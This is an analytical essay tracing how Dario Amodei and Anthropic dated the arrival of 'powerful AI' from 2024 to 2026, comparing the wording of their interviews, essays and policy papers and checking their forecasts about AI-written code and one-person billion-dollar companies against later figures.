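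The steps also look even when plotted against time, but on Amodei's own figures each one costs several times as much as the last. Spending would have to more than quadruple every year to go from $1 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027. If it only doubled each year, it would reach $100 billion in about 2031. Better chips and algorithms would make up some of the difference, but the 2026 and 2027 dates still depend on companies continuing to find enormous sums. Amodei added that even $100 billion might not be enough, in which case developers would need still more computing power or a more efficient way of using it.

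School levels are an odd scale to extrapolate on. The steps are unequal for people, since an undergraduate degree takes about four years after high school and a PhD perhaps five or six more. The top of the scale, work that could win a Nobel Prize, isn't a school level at all. Most people with PhDs never do such work, however long they try, which suggests that the last step involves something other than more of the same work.

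School levels also imply that whoever reaches one has mastered those below it, which is roughly true of students but not of AI models. Amodei knew this, and had given up the idea of a single scale of intelligence by 2023. The Fridman interview contains an example. Models were approaching PhD level on difficult questions, but Claude still misclicked when using a computer, and Anthropic was warning customers that they could not leave it to run "for minutes and minutes". Powerful AI has to work alone for days or weeks. Getting from ten minutes of unsupervised work to a 40-hour week is a 240-fold increase, and "PhD level" doesn't indicate how long that should take. Amodei guessed that models would do computer tasks very reliably in about a year, with the same training methods that had worked for code.

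In early 2026, in his second interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the progression from high school to college to PhD had gone roughly as he expected, though it was "a little bit uneven". The unevenness matters more for powerful AI than for most thresholds, because the arrival date depends on a model's weakest ability.

Amodei was much surer about one of the requirements, enough computing capacity to run millions of copies of a model. Companies in 2024 were running thousands of copies, or perhaps tens of thousands. He said that "certainly within two to three years" clusters would be large enough to run millions, whether or not the models were powerful by then. Counted from November 2024, that is November 2026 to November 2027, which starts ten months after the essay's earliest date.

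Amodei complained to Fridman that people talk about AGI as though it will appear at a specific moment. He compared this to talking about "supercomputers" in 1995. Computers were getting faster and would eventually do remarkable things, but they didn't turn into a new kind of machine on any particular day. He expects AI to improve along a similarly smooth curve. If he is right, two well-informed people could look at the same models and disagree by a year about when powerful AI arrived, so a forecast of "2026 or 2027" can't really be precise to less than a year.

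### Data, chips and unknown obstacles

When asked what might stop progress short of human level, Amodei first mentioned a shortage of good data. The internet has only so much text, much of it is repetitive or written to rank well in search results, and a growing share may come from AI. He thought developers would probably get around this by having models produce their own training data. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with no ability at the board game Go and became better than any human by playing against itself. The other solution he described was to train models to reason at length before answering.

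The Go example is more encouraging for some fields than for others. The rules of Go determine who has won, so every game gave the program a clear result to learn from. A computer can likewise check a proof or test code by running it. It can't judge a novel that way, or a theory in biology that takes two years of experiments to confirm, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both writing and biology.

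Amodei's casual remark that "maybe Taiwan gets blown up or something" referred to a serious risk. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could delay powerful AI by years. Such a war would have little to do with how well scaling works, and trends in model performance could not predict it.

His third possibility, which is harder to plan for, was that models might just stop improving "for a reason we don't understand". Developers might then need a new architecture or a new training technique. He had seen no sign of this. When progress had seemed to level off before, the cause had sometimes been a numerical problem that researchers could fix.

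Amodei's main reason for discounting these obstacles was that earlier ones had been overcome. Critics had said models could learn grammar but not meaning, and then that they could write a sentence but not a paragraph. In 2024 they were saying models would run out of data or could not reason. Each time, he said, researchers had found a way around the problem or scaling had removed it. There had been many more convincing obstacles in 2020, and he suspected the remaining ones would be overcome too.

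This argument is reasonable, and the critics' record was poor, but the obstacles that fall first are likely to be the easier ones, so those that remain may be harder than the average of those already overcome. Overcoming every known obstacle also wouldn't show whether there are unknown ones. Amodei more or less conceded this when he told Fridman that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to suggest the next two years would be like the last ten, though he was still willing to bet that they would be.

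## January to April 2025: "2026 or 2027" in public statements and policy papers

In November 2024 Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 as the date for powerful AI, then told Fridman that he expected a mild delay. On 6 January 2025 the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, an opinion article by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted, without mentioning a delay, that "by 2027" AI from the leading laboratories "will likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners" in most fields of science and engineering.

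The October essay gave 2026 as the earliest date, while here 2027 is the latest date, and "will likely" means a chance above one half. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, a twelve-month difference in a forecast of only two years.

The threshold had also changed a little. The essay's list of fields included writing, which Amodei and Pottinger left out, so a model could now qualify without being able to write a good novel. But they also described AI completing tasks that would take people "months or years", such as curing diseases, where the essay had referred to hours, days or weeks. This may be a smaller change than it looks, because the essay's model works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and at 50 times human speed a year's work takes about a week.

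### Three answers at Davos

Later in January, Amodei gave a date at least three times at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. He told the business channel CNBC that AI might excel at nearly everything people do within two to three years, according to Weights & Biases' summary of the interview, *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*. Counted from January 2025, that is January 2027 to January 2028.

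Amodei was more careful with the Wall Street Journal. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* quotes him as saying "I don't know exactly when it'll come" and that he didn't know "if it'll be 2027". He thought it could plausibly take longer than that, though not "a whole bunch longer", before AI was "better than almost all humans at almost everything". This is close to what he had told Fridman.

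On 23 January Amodei joined a panel at the forum and sounded surer. According to the session report in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025), he said that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" AI that is "broadly better than almost all humans" at nearly everything. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* has nearly the same quotation. Both outlets paraphrase the date, one using "suggesting" and the other "believes", so any hedge he put before it is missing. PYMNTS adds that he had grown "more confident" over the previous three to six months, and that he had seen some models begin to match PhD students in mathematics, programming and biology.

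The three answers are consistent with one opinion, roughly that 2027 was a good guess and a year's delay was quite possible. But if AI reached this level in the middle of 2028, the CNBC and panel forecasts would be wrong, while the answer to the Journal would probably still be right, since few people would call six months "a whole bunch".

"Better than almost all humans at almost everything" is also a different threshold from powerful AI, although Amodei uses the two almost interchangeably. In a specialized field, the threshold is much lower. Most adults know very little organic chemistry, so a decent undergraduate is already better at it than almost all humans, but far below Nobel level. "Almost everything" does cover far more than "most relevant fields", but the phrase leaves out the weeks of unsupervised work and the millions of copies. A model could therefore arguably meet the Davos description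 some time before it met the full definition.

Most of the headlines came from the Journal interview, which was the most hedged of the three. The description of the video itself, The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Anthropic's Race to Build a Smarter Claude and Human-Level AI* (2025), used the vague "within just a few years", which fits what he said, but lowered the threshold to "human-level intelligence". Other outlets were more specific:

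- Windows Central wrote "within 3 years" in its headline and included "even robotics". Amodei had put robotics in a separate, later stage, which he dated only as "eventually".
- ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* ran the headline "AI smarter than humans as of 2027". Its version of the quotation runs his sentences together and loses the remark that he didn't know if it would be 2027.
- The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) appeared a month later. It printed that remark in full, below a headline that gave 2027 as the latest date.

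Windows Central and the Tribune both report that Amodei gave the Journal a range of two to three years. The passage they quote doesn't include that range, though the range matches what he told CNBC.

### The essay on DeepSeek and export controls

At the end of January, Amodei put the date in writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on some tasks, apparently at much lower cost, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by about 17%. Amodei argued that this made American limits on chip sales to China more important. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and "is most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

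"Most likely" could mean that the chance of arrival in those two years is above one half, or only that no other two-year period is more probable. Someone who gave 2026–2027 a 35% chance and 2028–2029 a 30% chance, with the rest spread over later years and never, could call 2026–2027 the most likely period while thinking that powerful AI would probably arrive later or never. Either way, the essay's forecast is earlier than the one in the Fridman interview, where the most likely outcome was some delay beyond those years.

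Amodei did not show how he arrived at the date, but he explained the trends behind it more fully than he had in 2024. One is scaling, which he illustrated with invented numbers. If a model that cost $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one that cost $10 million might solve 40% and one that cost $100 million might solve 60%. A further factor of ten "may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate and PhD skill level". The other is falling cost. He guessed that the price of training a model of a given quality was dropping about fourfold a year, compared with the 1.68-fold yearly gain from better algorithms that his team had estimated in 2020. He argued that companies spend the savings on smarter models.

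These figures allow a rough check on his November argument, in which models climbed about one school level a year. He had guessed then that spending would rise from around $1 billion in 2024 to more than $10 billion in 2026, or a little over threefold a year. Multiplied by the fourfold fall in cost, that gives about 12 or 13 times as much effective training each year, slightly more than one of his factors of ten. The trends in spending and school levels therefore agree fairly well, but they don't help with the harder question of how many factors of ten separate a PhD student from a country of geniuses.

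The essay's budget also fits the dates, since on his November figures companies would have "tens of billions" to spend in roughly the period he named. On this reading, 2026–2027 is partly a forecast of when companies can afford the attempt, so the date would depend on investors as much as on research.

Amodei also described a newer source of progress. In 2024 developers had begun using reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, to teach models to reason step by step before answering. Spending on this second stage was still so small that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and companies were racing to raise it to hundreds of millions and beyond. That is a good reason to expect fast improvement in the short run, though he noted that the gains were in tasks with objectively measurable results, such as mathematics and coding competitions.

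DeepSeek's success did not change his predicted date. He reasoned that a model built a year after its American rivals should cost about a quarter as much. He also judged DeepSeek's model to be about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, so one-eighth of the cost would be "totally normal". He wrote that his calculations had always allowed for such savings.

In the next paragraph he dropped "most likely" and set the rest of his argument in those years. He wrote that 2026–2027 could bring either of two "starkly different worlds", depending on whether China gets millions of chips, and that several American companies "will definitely" have them. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quoted the earlier sentence with "most likely" intact, whereas most headlines about his Davos answer to the Journal left out the hedge.

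### The Paris statement and its 2030 limit

In February, after an international AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said in a statement that time was short. It predicted that, possibly "by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)", AI systems' capabilities would be best thought of as a new state full of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

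This is a weaker claim than a few weeks earlier, when 2026 and 2027 were described as "most likely" and not just possible. Amodei's opinion probably did not change that much in so short a time. The years stayed the same from January to April while the confidence expressed in them rose and fell, and it seems more likely that he and his company were not choosing their words with a particular probability in mind.

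The parenthesis matters more because it gives a latest date with near certainty, which he had not done in 2024. In November he had only been willing to bet on "this decade". If "almost certainly" means about 95%, the chance that anything delays powerful AI past December 2030 is only about 5%. That has to cover the data shortage, the war over Taiwan and the unexplained stall that he had listed for Fridman, as well as a deliberate slowdown by governments, for which he had made an exception in 2023. The Paris statement includes no such exception and no argument for the 2030 limit.

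It is still the most useful date from these months for checking his forecasts, because a miss would be hard to explain away. Only the phrase "best thought of as" is vague. In January 2031, two people could agree on what every model can do and still disagree about whether AI is best thought of as a country of geniuses or as a very good set of tools.

On 28 February the New York Times released a podcast interview with Amodei, Hard Fork's *Anthropic's C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025). The hosts advertised a discussion of his hopes and fears for AI "over the next two years", a period ending in February 2027. The phrase describes the topic of the interview and is not another forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

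### The wordings of 6 March

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national plan for AI. Anthropic (2025) sent its answer to the Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March and put a summary on its website. Together, the two documents contain four statements about when powerful AI will arrive, each worded differently.

Anthropic was bluntest in the submission's introduction: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." President Trump's term ends in January 2029. One page later, after defining powerful AI, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The conclusion refers to the presidential term again, with a small hedge: "We believe that extremely powerful AI technology will be developed during this Administration." In the web summary, Anthropic attributed its forecast to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*: "we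 expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 ...".

| Document | Verb | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "could come" | 2026 | None |
| Submission, introduction | "will be built" | None | January 2029 |
| Submission, section defining powerful AI | "could emerge" | Late 2026 or 2027 | None |
| Submission, conclusion | "We believe", "will be developed" | None | January 2029 |
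| Web summary | "We expect", "will emerge" | Late 2026 | Early 2027 |

The submission's earliest date, late 2026, and its latest, January 2029, are compatible and give a window of a little over two years. The passages differ in confidence, from "could" to "we believe" to "will". The strongest version is on the first page, where it appears without "could" and before the definition of powerful AI. The conclusion refers to "extremely powerful AI technology", which isn't quite the defined term, so Anthropic could perhaps argue later that it meant something looser.

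The limit also moved almost two years earlier in less than a month, from the end of 2030 in the Paris statement to January 2029, and the wording changed from "almost certainly" to "will".

The web summary makes a stronger claim than the submission in three ways. It replaces "could" with "we expect", which makes arrival more likely than not instead of merely possible. It drops "as soon as", so late 2026 becomes the start of the expected period rather than the earliest possible date. It also adds "early" to 2027, which excludes most of that year. If "late 2026" starts in October and "early 2027" ends in March, the expected period is about six months long. Powerful AI that arrived in the summer of 2028 would be consistent with the submission but more than a year later than the summary predicted.

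The credit to *Machines of Loving Grace* is wrong. In that essay, Amodei expressed no expectation, did not mention late 2026 or early 2027 and gave no latest date. He had also addressed this reading publicly in November 2024, when, as PYMNTS reported, he told Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date and not necessarily the most likely one. The submission handles the essay better, giving the dates as Anthropic's own, "based on current research trajectories", and referring readers to the essay for a fuller discussion.

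The stronger sentence appeared on Anthropic's website but not in the document the White House received. The difference is easy to miss because the two texts share a date, a subject and most of their wording.

Both texts also use a shorter definition of powerful AI than the essay did. They list four properties: intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, the ability to use every digital interface, autonomous work over periods as long as weeks, and control of physical equipment through digital connections. They omit the essay's millions of copies and its requirement to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they drop writing from the example disciplines. "Matching or exceeding" is also slightly easier to satisfy than the essay's "smarter than". Anthropic kept the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which suggests large numbers, but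 a single slow system could have all four listed properties. The change affects the dates, because a system could meet the March definition in early 2027 and still not meet the essay's until large enough clusters existed, which on Amodei's estimate to Fridman might not be until November 2027.

Anthropic also made a few dated predictions in the submission that will be easier to check. It projected that by 2027 training a single leading model would need clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It also expected "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, especially in areas relevant to biological weapons and cybersecurity. That period runs from March 2027 to March 2029, starting about when the web summary's window closes.

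### Where "late 2026 or early 2027" went

In January and February Amodei and Anthropic had spoken of "2026 or 2027" without saying which part of either year. "Late 2026" appears in the submission of 6 March and "early 2027" in the web summary. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, used both in an interview with Politico the same week. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes him in *5 Questions for Jack Clark* as saying "we have this notion" that powerful AI systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. Clark then lists properties that closely match those in the submission. He had also announced that in 2025 he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" about how quickly powerful AI was arriving. Willison usually ignores such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he made an exception for Clark because he thought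 well of Clark's newsletter.

The summary was more convenient than the submission, which is ten pages long with dates scattered throughout. An automated account reposted the summary on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. Readers there saw the "we expect" sentence near the top but had to follow a link to find "could emerge as soon as". When Redwood Research later examined the prediction, it quoted the stronger wording and put "by early 2027" in its title. That was a fair reading of what Anthropic had published, although Redwood also changed "powerful AI" to "AGI" in the title.

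People who cite early 2027 as Anthropic's date are therefore quoting the company correctly, unless they attribute the date to Amodei's essay or to the submission itself.

### Two to four years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence

Amodei gave a later range four days after the submission. On 10 March he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The talk became famous for a forecast about AI writing code, but he also said that if the same trends continued for "another two years, three years, maybe four years", there would be models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields. He said these models would do any remote work that people do, including tasks that take days, weeks or months.

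Counted from the talk, that range runs from March 2027 to March 2029. It barely overlaps with the web summary's range, which ends at about the time this one begins. It fits the submission much better, because it ends only two months after the presidential term. If his central estimate is the middle of the range, March 2028, it is consistent with the mild delay he had described in November.

He then put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent." He added that the technology might stop where it was or in a few months, and that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. This forecast is better than the others from these months because it has a window and a probability, and its threshold is close to the full definition of powerful AI.

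Amodei's estimate of 70 or 80 percent is hard to reconcile with the Paris statement. Suppose powerful AI has a 75% chance of arriving by March 2029 and, again taking "almost certainly" as 95%, a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Then in four-fifths of the cases where it misses the March 2029 date, it would arrive within the next 21 months. But Amodei described a miss as progress stopping altogether, and a technology that stalls for years in 2025 is unlikely to recover by 2030. The conflict is worse if the percentage refers to the trend as a whole and not to the two to four years, because that leaves a 20% or 30% chance that the trend never produces powerful AI. Either he had become less sure since February, or "almost certainly" was too strong. The second seems more likely, since he chose the percentage while talking through how he might be wrong.

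In the same talk he estimated that spending on models was growing about tenfold a year, well above the rate implied by the dollar figures he had given Fridman. Combined with the fourfold fall in costs, that would mean 40 times as much effective training every year, or about 1.6 factors of ten. If one factor of ten takes a model from undergraduate to PhD level, two to four years at that rate would bring roughly three to six more steps of the same size. No one knows whether that would be enough for Nobel-level work, but it helps explain why he thought models could reach that level in a few years.

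### April: "as soon as 2026 or 2027"

In April Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on the study of what happens inside AI models. In it he repeated his earlier claim that AI on the level of a country of geniuses could arrive "as soon as 2026 or 2027".

In April, Amodei paraphrased his own claim and again gave 2026 or 2027 as the earliest date. This is weaker than some of his other writing, since in January he had called those two years most likely. Anthropic had made him sound more certain when it paraphrased him in March.

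Amodei wrote in the essay that he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, researchers will be able to scan a model for hidden faults about as reliably as doctors use MRI. Powerful AI might arrive years before that, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without understanding how they work. This argument requires only that powerful AI "could" arrive by 2027, because even a one-in-four chance would be a good reason to hurry. Anthropic had set itself the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

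He also described how powerful AI could arrive later than the trend indicates, if democracies chose to wait. If export controls gave them a lead of one or two years over China, they might "spend" part of it on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to get there at the same time, and he thought competition would then make any slowdown essentially impossible.

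## Forecasts about code and one-person companies that have come due

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that models might match Nobel Prize winners in two to four years. Shortly afterward, the host asked about jobs, and Amodei made two shorter-term forecasts about programming, where he thought AI was making the most progress. He said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

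He spoke on 10 March 2025, so the window for 90% ran from 10 June to 10 September. The date for "essentially all" is March 2026 if the twelve months start from the talk rather than from the day AI reaches 90%. Only missing the 90% window would contradict his forecast, because he expected 90% but said only that the rest "may" happen.

He expected programmers would still have to state what a program was for, settle its overall design, make it work with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands" too, but he gave no date.

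He also didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but the question was about employment in general, and many listeners probably took "the code" to mean code everywhere. When he restated the forecast that October, he again spoke of 90% of code without limiting it to Anthropic. He mentioned the company only when he defended the result. Reading the forecast as a claim about Anthropic is therefore generous to him, but that is the version we have the most data to check.

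### Amodei's own verdict in autumn 2025

Amodei assessed the forecast twice that autumn, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes both statements. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Only the highest of those figures meets the forecast. In October, at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was the case "on many teams", but not uniformly.

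That reply makes the claim much weaker. If AI writes 90% of the code for half of a company's teams and 30% for the other half, and both halves produce the same amount of code, it writes 60% of the company's code. Journalists mostly reported the stronger version. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) applied the figure to the whole company, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams". This was partly excusable, because in a Salesforce transcript from Dreamforce, a speaker for Anthropic also says, without qualification, that Claude wrote 90% of "the code we write today".

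Redwood, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, estimated that the true figure was about 50%, counting lines that engineers had merged into a shared codebase. It thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Redwood based its estimate on public statements and private conversations, some of them with Anthropic employees. It also guessed that the share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included every useful piece of code, such as single-use scripts. It expected the figure for merged code to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast.

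Redwood was less troubled by the missed date than by Amodei's failure to admit the miss clearly. He had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was advancing quickly, so Redwood advised against trusting his offhand figures unless Anthropic backed them with something more precise. That advice seems fair, although Redwood also noted that people often misquote him. He had said AI "may" be writing essentially all code, and many reported that he expected it.

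### Why the January figure is higher than the May figure

In January 2026 Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, but did not explain how that share was measured. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, gave a lower figure with a definition, putting Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026.

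The May figure is lower because it counts fewer kinds of code, not because Claude had started writing less of it. A footnote explains that the figure covers only lines that went into production, while Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code when they estimated 90% or more. For example, if Claude wrote 80,000 of the 100,000 lines that engineers merged in a month, its share of production code would be 80%. If it also wrote 100,000 lines of throwaway scripts that month, its share of all the code would be 180,000 lines out of 200,000, or 90%.

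The May figure is also conservative. Anthropic's system for tracing who wrote a line has gaps, and other software automatically generated some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude. People therefore typed less than the remaining 20% by hand.

The next figure came from the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the amended version of 2 November, which puts the figure at more than 90% of code contributions in September. A prospectus is better evidence than a remark on stage, because a company can be sued over false statements in its prospectus. But "contributions" is vaguer than "lines merged to production", and Anthropic may not have counted the same thing as in May. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) changed the claim by applying the percentage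 to Claude's own code instead of Anthropic's.

| Date and source | Months after the forecast | Claude's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Amodei | 6 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic, undefined |
| October 2025, Redwood Research | 7 | About 50% | Merged lines, an outside estimate |
| January 2026, Axios | 10 | 90% | Programming for Anthropic's products, undefined |
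| May 2026, Anthropic | 14 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and traced to Claude |
| September 2026, Europa Press | 18 | Over 90% | "Code contributions" |

### How late the 90% forecast was

Merged code is the better standard, because people usually mean merged code when they talk about how much an engineer has written. Anthropic had presumably not reached 90% by that measure in May 2026, or it would have said so. If "contributions" means roughly the same thing, Anthropic reached 90% by September. In that case, the change took 14 to 18 months rather than the 3 to 6 Amodei had expected, so his forecast was 8 to 12 months late. Redwood's estimate of 9 to 15 months was much closer.

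If scripts and experiments count, Anthropic reached 90% by January 2026 at the latest, four months after the deadline. It may have done so on time, if Redwood's guess about this broader count was right.

Amodei's expectation of rapid change was still largely correct. Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs itself. A month later, Amodei forecast a jump to 90% within half a year. He was wrong about the date, but a forecast of a few percentage points of growth a year would have been much further off.

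The forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code by March 2026 did not come true across Anthropic. It had come true for some employees, including one who said in May that they had last written any code themselves about five months earlier.

The same delay may not apply to the larger forecast from that talk, which put Nobel-level models between March 2027 and March 2029. Code is an unusually favorable field for AI because a computer can check it. If Amodei's forecasts run late by a fixed year, the window becomes March 2028 to March 2030. If they run late in proportion, so that six months becomes eighteen, it becomes March 2031 to March 2037. One forecast isn't enough to tell which adjustment is right, or whether either is.

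### Share of code and speed of work

The share of code written by AI matters to Amodei's larger forecast mainly because it might speed up research. He argues that models good at coding and AI research will help build the next models faster. A high share doesn't prove that this is happening, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have written.

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who still typed as much as in 2024 would account for one-eighth of that total, leaving 87.5% for Claude. So a share close to 90% is possible even if nobody has stopped writing code by hand. The prospectus gives a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter. That rise is so steep for one quarter that part of it may come from a change in what Anthropic counts.

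Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood had guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of code, the gain would be less than twofold. One reader objected that this would require a steep fall in the quality of merged code, and suggested the gain would be at least fourfold. The poll result is closer to the reader's estimate, but it measures what people believe about their own output, and by March the models were much better than those Redwood had in mind.

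### Code outside Anthropic

If "the code" meant everyone's code, the forecast was clearly wrong. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026), which added that many software companies reported much lower shares than the leading AI laboratories. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but the production estimate would have to be too low by a factor of almost four for the forecast to be right.

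In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the largest site for storing code, with some activity by AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. That share includes projects where an agent wrote only a few lines. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were writing "most of the code at major AI companies". This is a weaker claim than 90%, and it leaves out nearly all employers of programmers.

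### The whole job of a software engineer

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei extended his forecast from writing code to the rest of a software engineer's work. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code and only edited what the model produced. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he then said, "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from the model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers "do end to end".

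The window runs from July 2026 to January 2027, so it was still open in early December 2026. The sentence contains "I don't know", "might" and "maybe", so almost no result would prove the claim wrong. The threshold is much higher than in the 2025 forecast, though, because "end to end" includes the parts of the work that he had then left to people: purpose, design, fitting in with other code, and security.

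By May 2026 Claude had taken over part of that list. Anthropic wrote that its engineers still supplied the goal but no longer needed to supply the method. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one session, an upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours. That work would normally take two or three days. A separate Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the 76% may be too high. Even if it is accurate, Claude failed or needed a person to step in on about a quarter of these problems.

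Security and review were further behind. Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before anyone merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, though even that is impressive because skilled engineers had missed them. Human review had meanwhile become a bottleneck, because Claude produced code faster than people could read it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, was more optimistic about his own product. He told Fortune (2026) in June that it might be "the first product that actually just takes off", since it was fully writing and reviewing its own code.

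The most recent evidence is about building AI models, which involves research as well as software engineering. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that Claude took part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development but reached a level called AL4 in only 26% of tasks. KSL described that share in the headline *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic's September post on the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February and said the estimate relied on ratings by its own models. If the rise has continued, the share could be well above 26% by January.

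Whether "most" comes true will depend on how the work is measured. Claude probably already does most of the work at Anthropic if it is counted in the hours an engineer would have needed in 2024, but probably not if it is counted in whole jobs taken from a vague request to a finished product with nobody stepping in. "All" looks out of reach by January, partly because Anthropic doesn't intend to allow it everywhere. According to Europa Press, the company doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive leading models without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. People could therefore still be doing part of the job when a model is able to do all of it, and Amodei's forecast was about what the model "is doing", not what it is able to do.

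### The billion-dollar company with one employee

In May 2025 Amodei reportedly predicted, with 70–80% confidence, that the first billion-dollar company with a single employee would appear in 2026. In early December, that year had less than four weeks left.

By June 2026, Amodei was describing the prediction more loosely, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had predicted AI would "enable single individuals to create billion-dollar companies". This version gives no year or probability. It also doesn't limit how many people work at the company, so a billion-dollar company with 50 employees would count if one person had founded it.

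The closest examples he gave were "teams of only a few people" with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which he did not name. If "billion-dollar" refers to a company's valuation, as it usually does for startups, such teams may already be worth enough to meet the forecast. A company with $200 million in annual revenue is worth $1 billion at five times revenue. But the original forecast was for a one-person company, so on his own evidence it had not come true by June.

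The forecast could also come true without anyone noticing. A private company has a public valuation only if investors buy a stake or someone acquires it, and a founder with no staff and plenty of income may not need investors. Anyone assessing the forecast would also have to decide whether contractors count as staff. A one-person company that pays an outside firm to answer its customers has outsourced that work rather than automated it with AI.

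Very small companies were worth $1 billion long before today's AI models. Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for about that much in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees. A one-person company of that value would be some evidence of how much of a founder's work AI can do, but it could succeed through a popular product and good timing, with AI far below Nobel level. Powerful AI could also arrive in a year when no founder chose to work alone.

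If 2026 ends without such a company, that will be stronger evidence against Amodei's confidence in his forecast than against his view of AI. The chance of a miss was 25% if his figure of 75% was right, and 90% if the real chance of such a company was 10%. A miss would therefore multiply the odds of the 10% figure, relative to his, by 3.6.

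## The dates given by Anthropic's other co-founders

Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Ben Mann have also given dates, often for different events from the one Amodei predicts. In 2025 Clark said when he expected powerful AI, and in 2026 he said when he expected AI that can build its own successor. Kaplan dated a decision he thinks people will have to make, and Mann dated superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything. Because these events differ, two of the co-founders can name different years without disagreeing.

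### Clark's testimony to Congress

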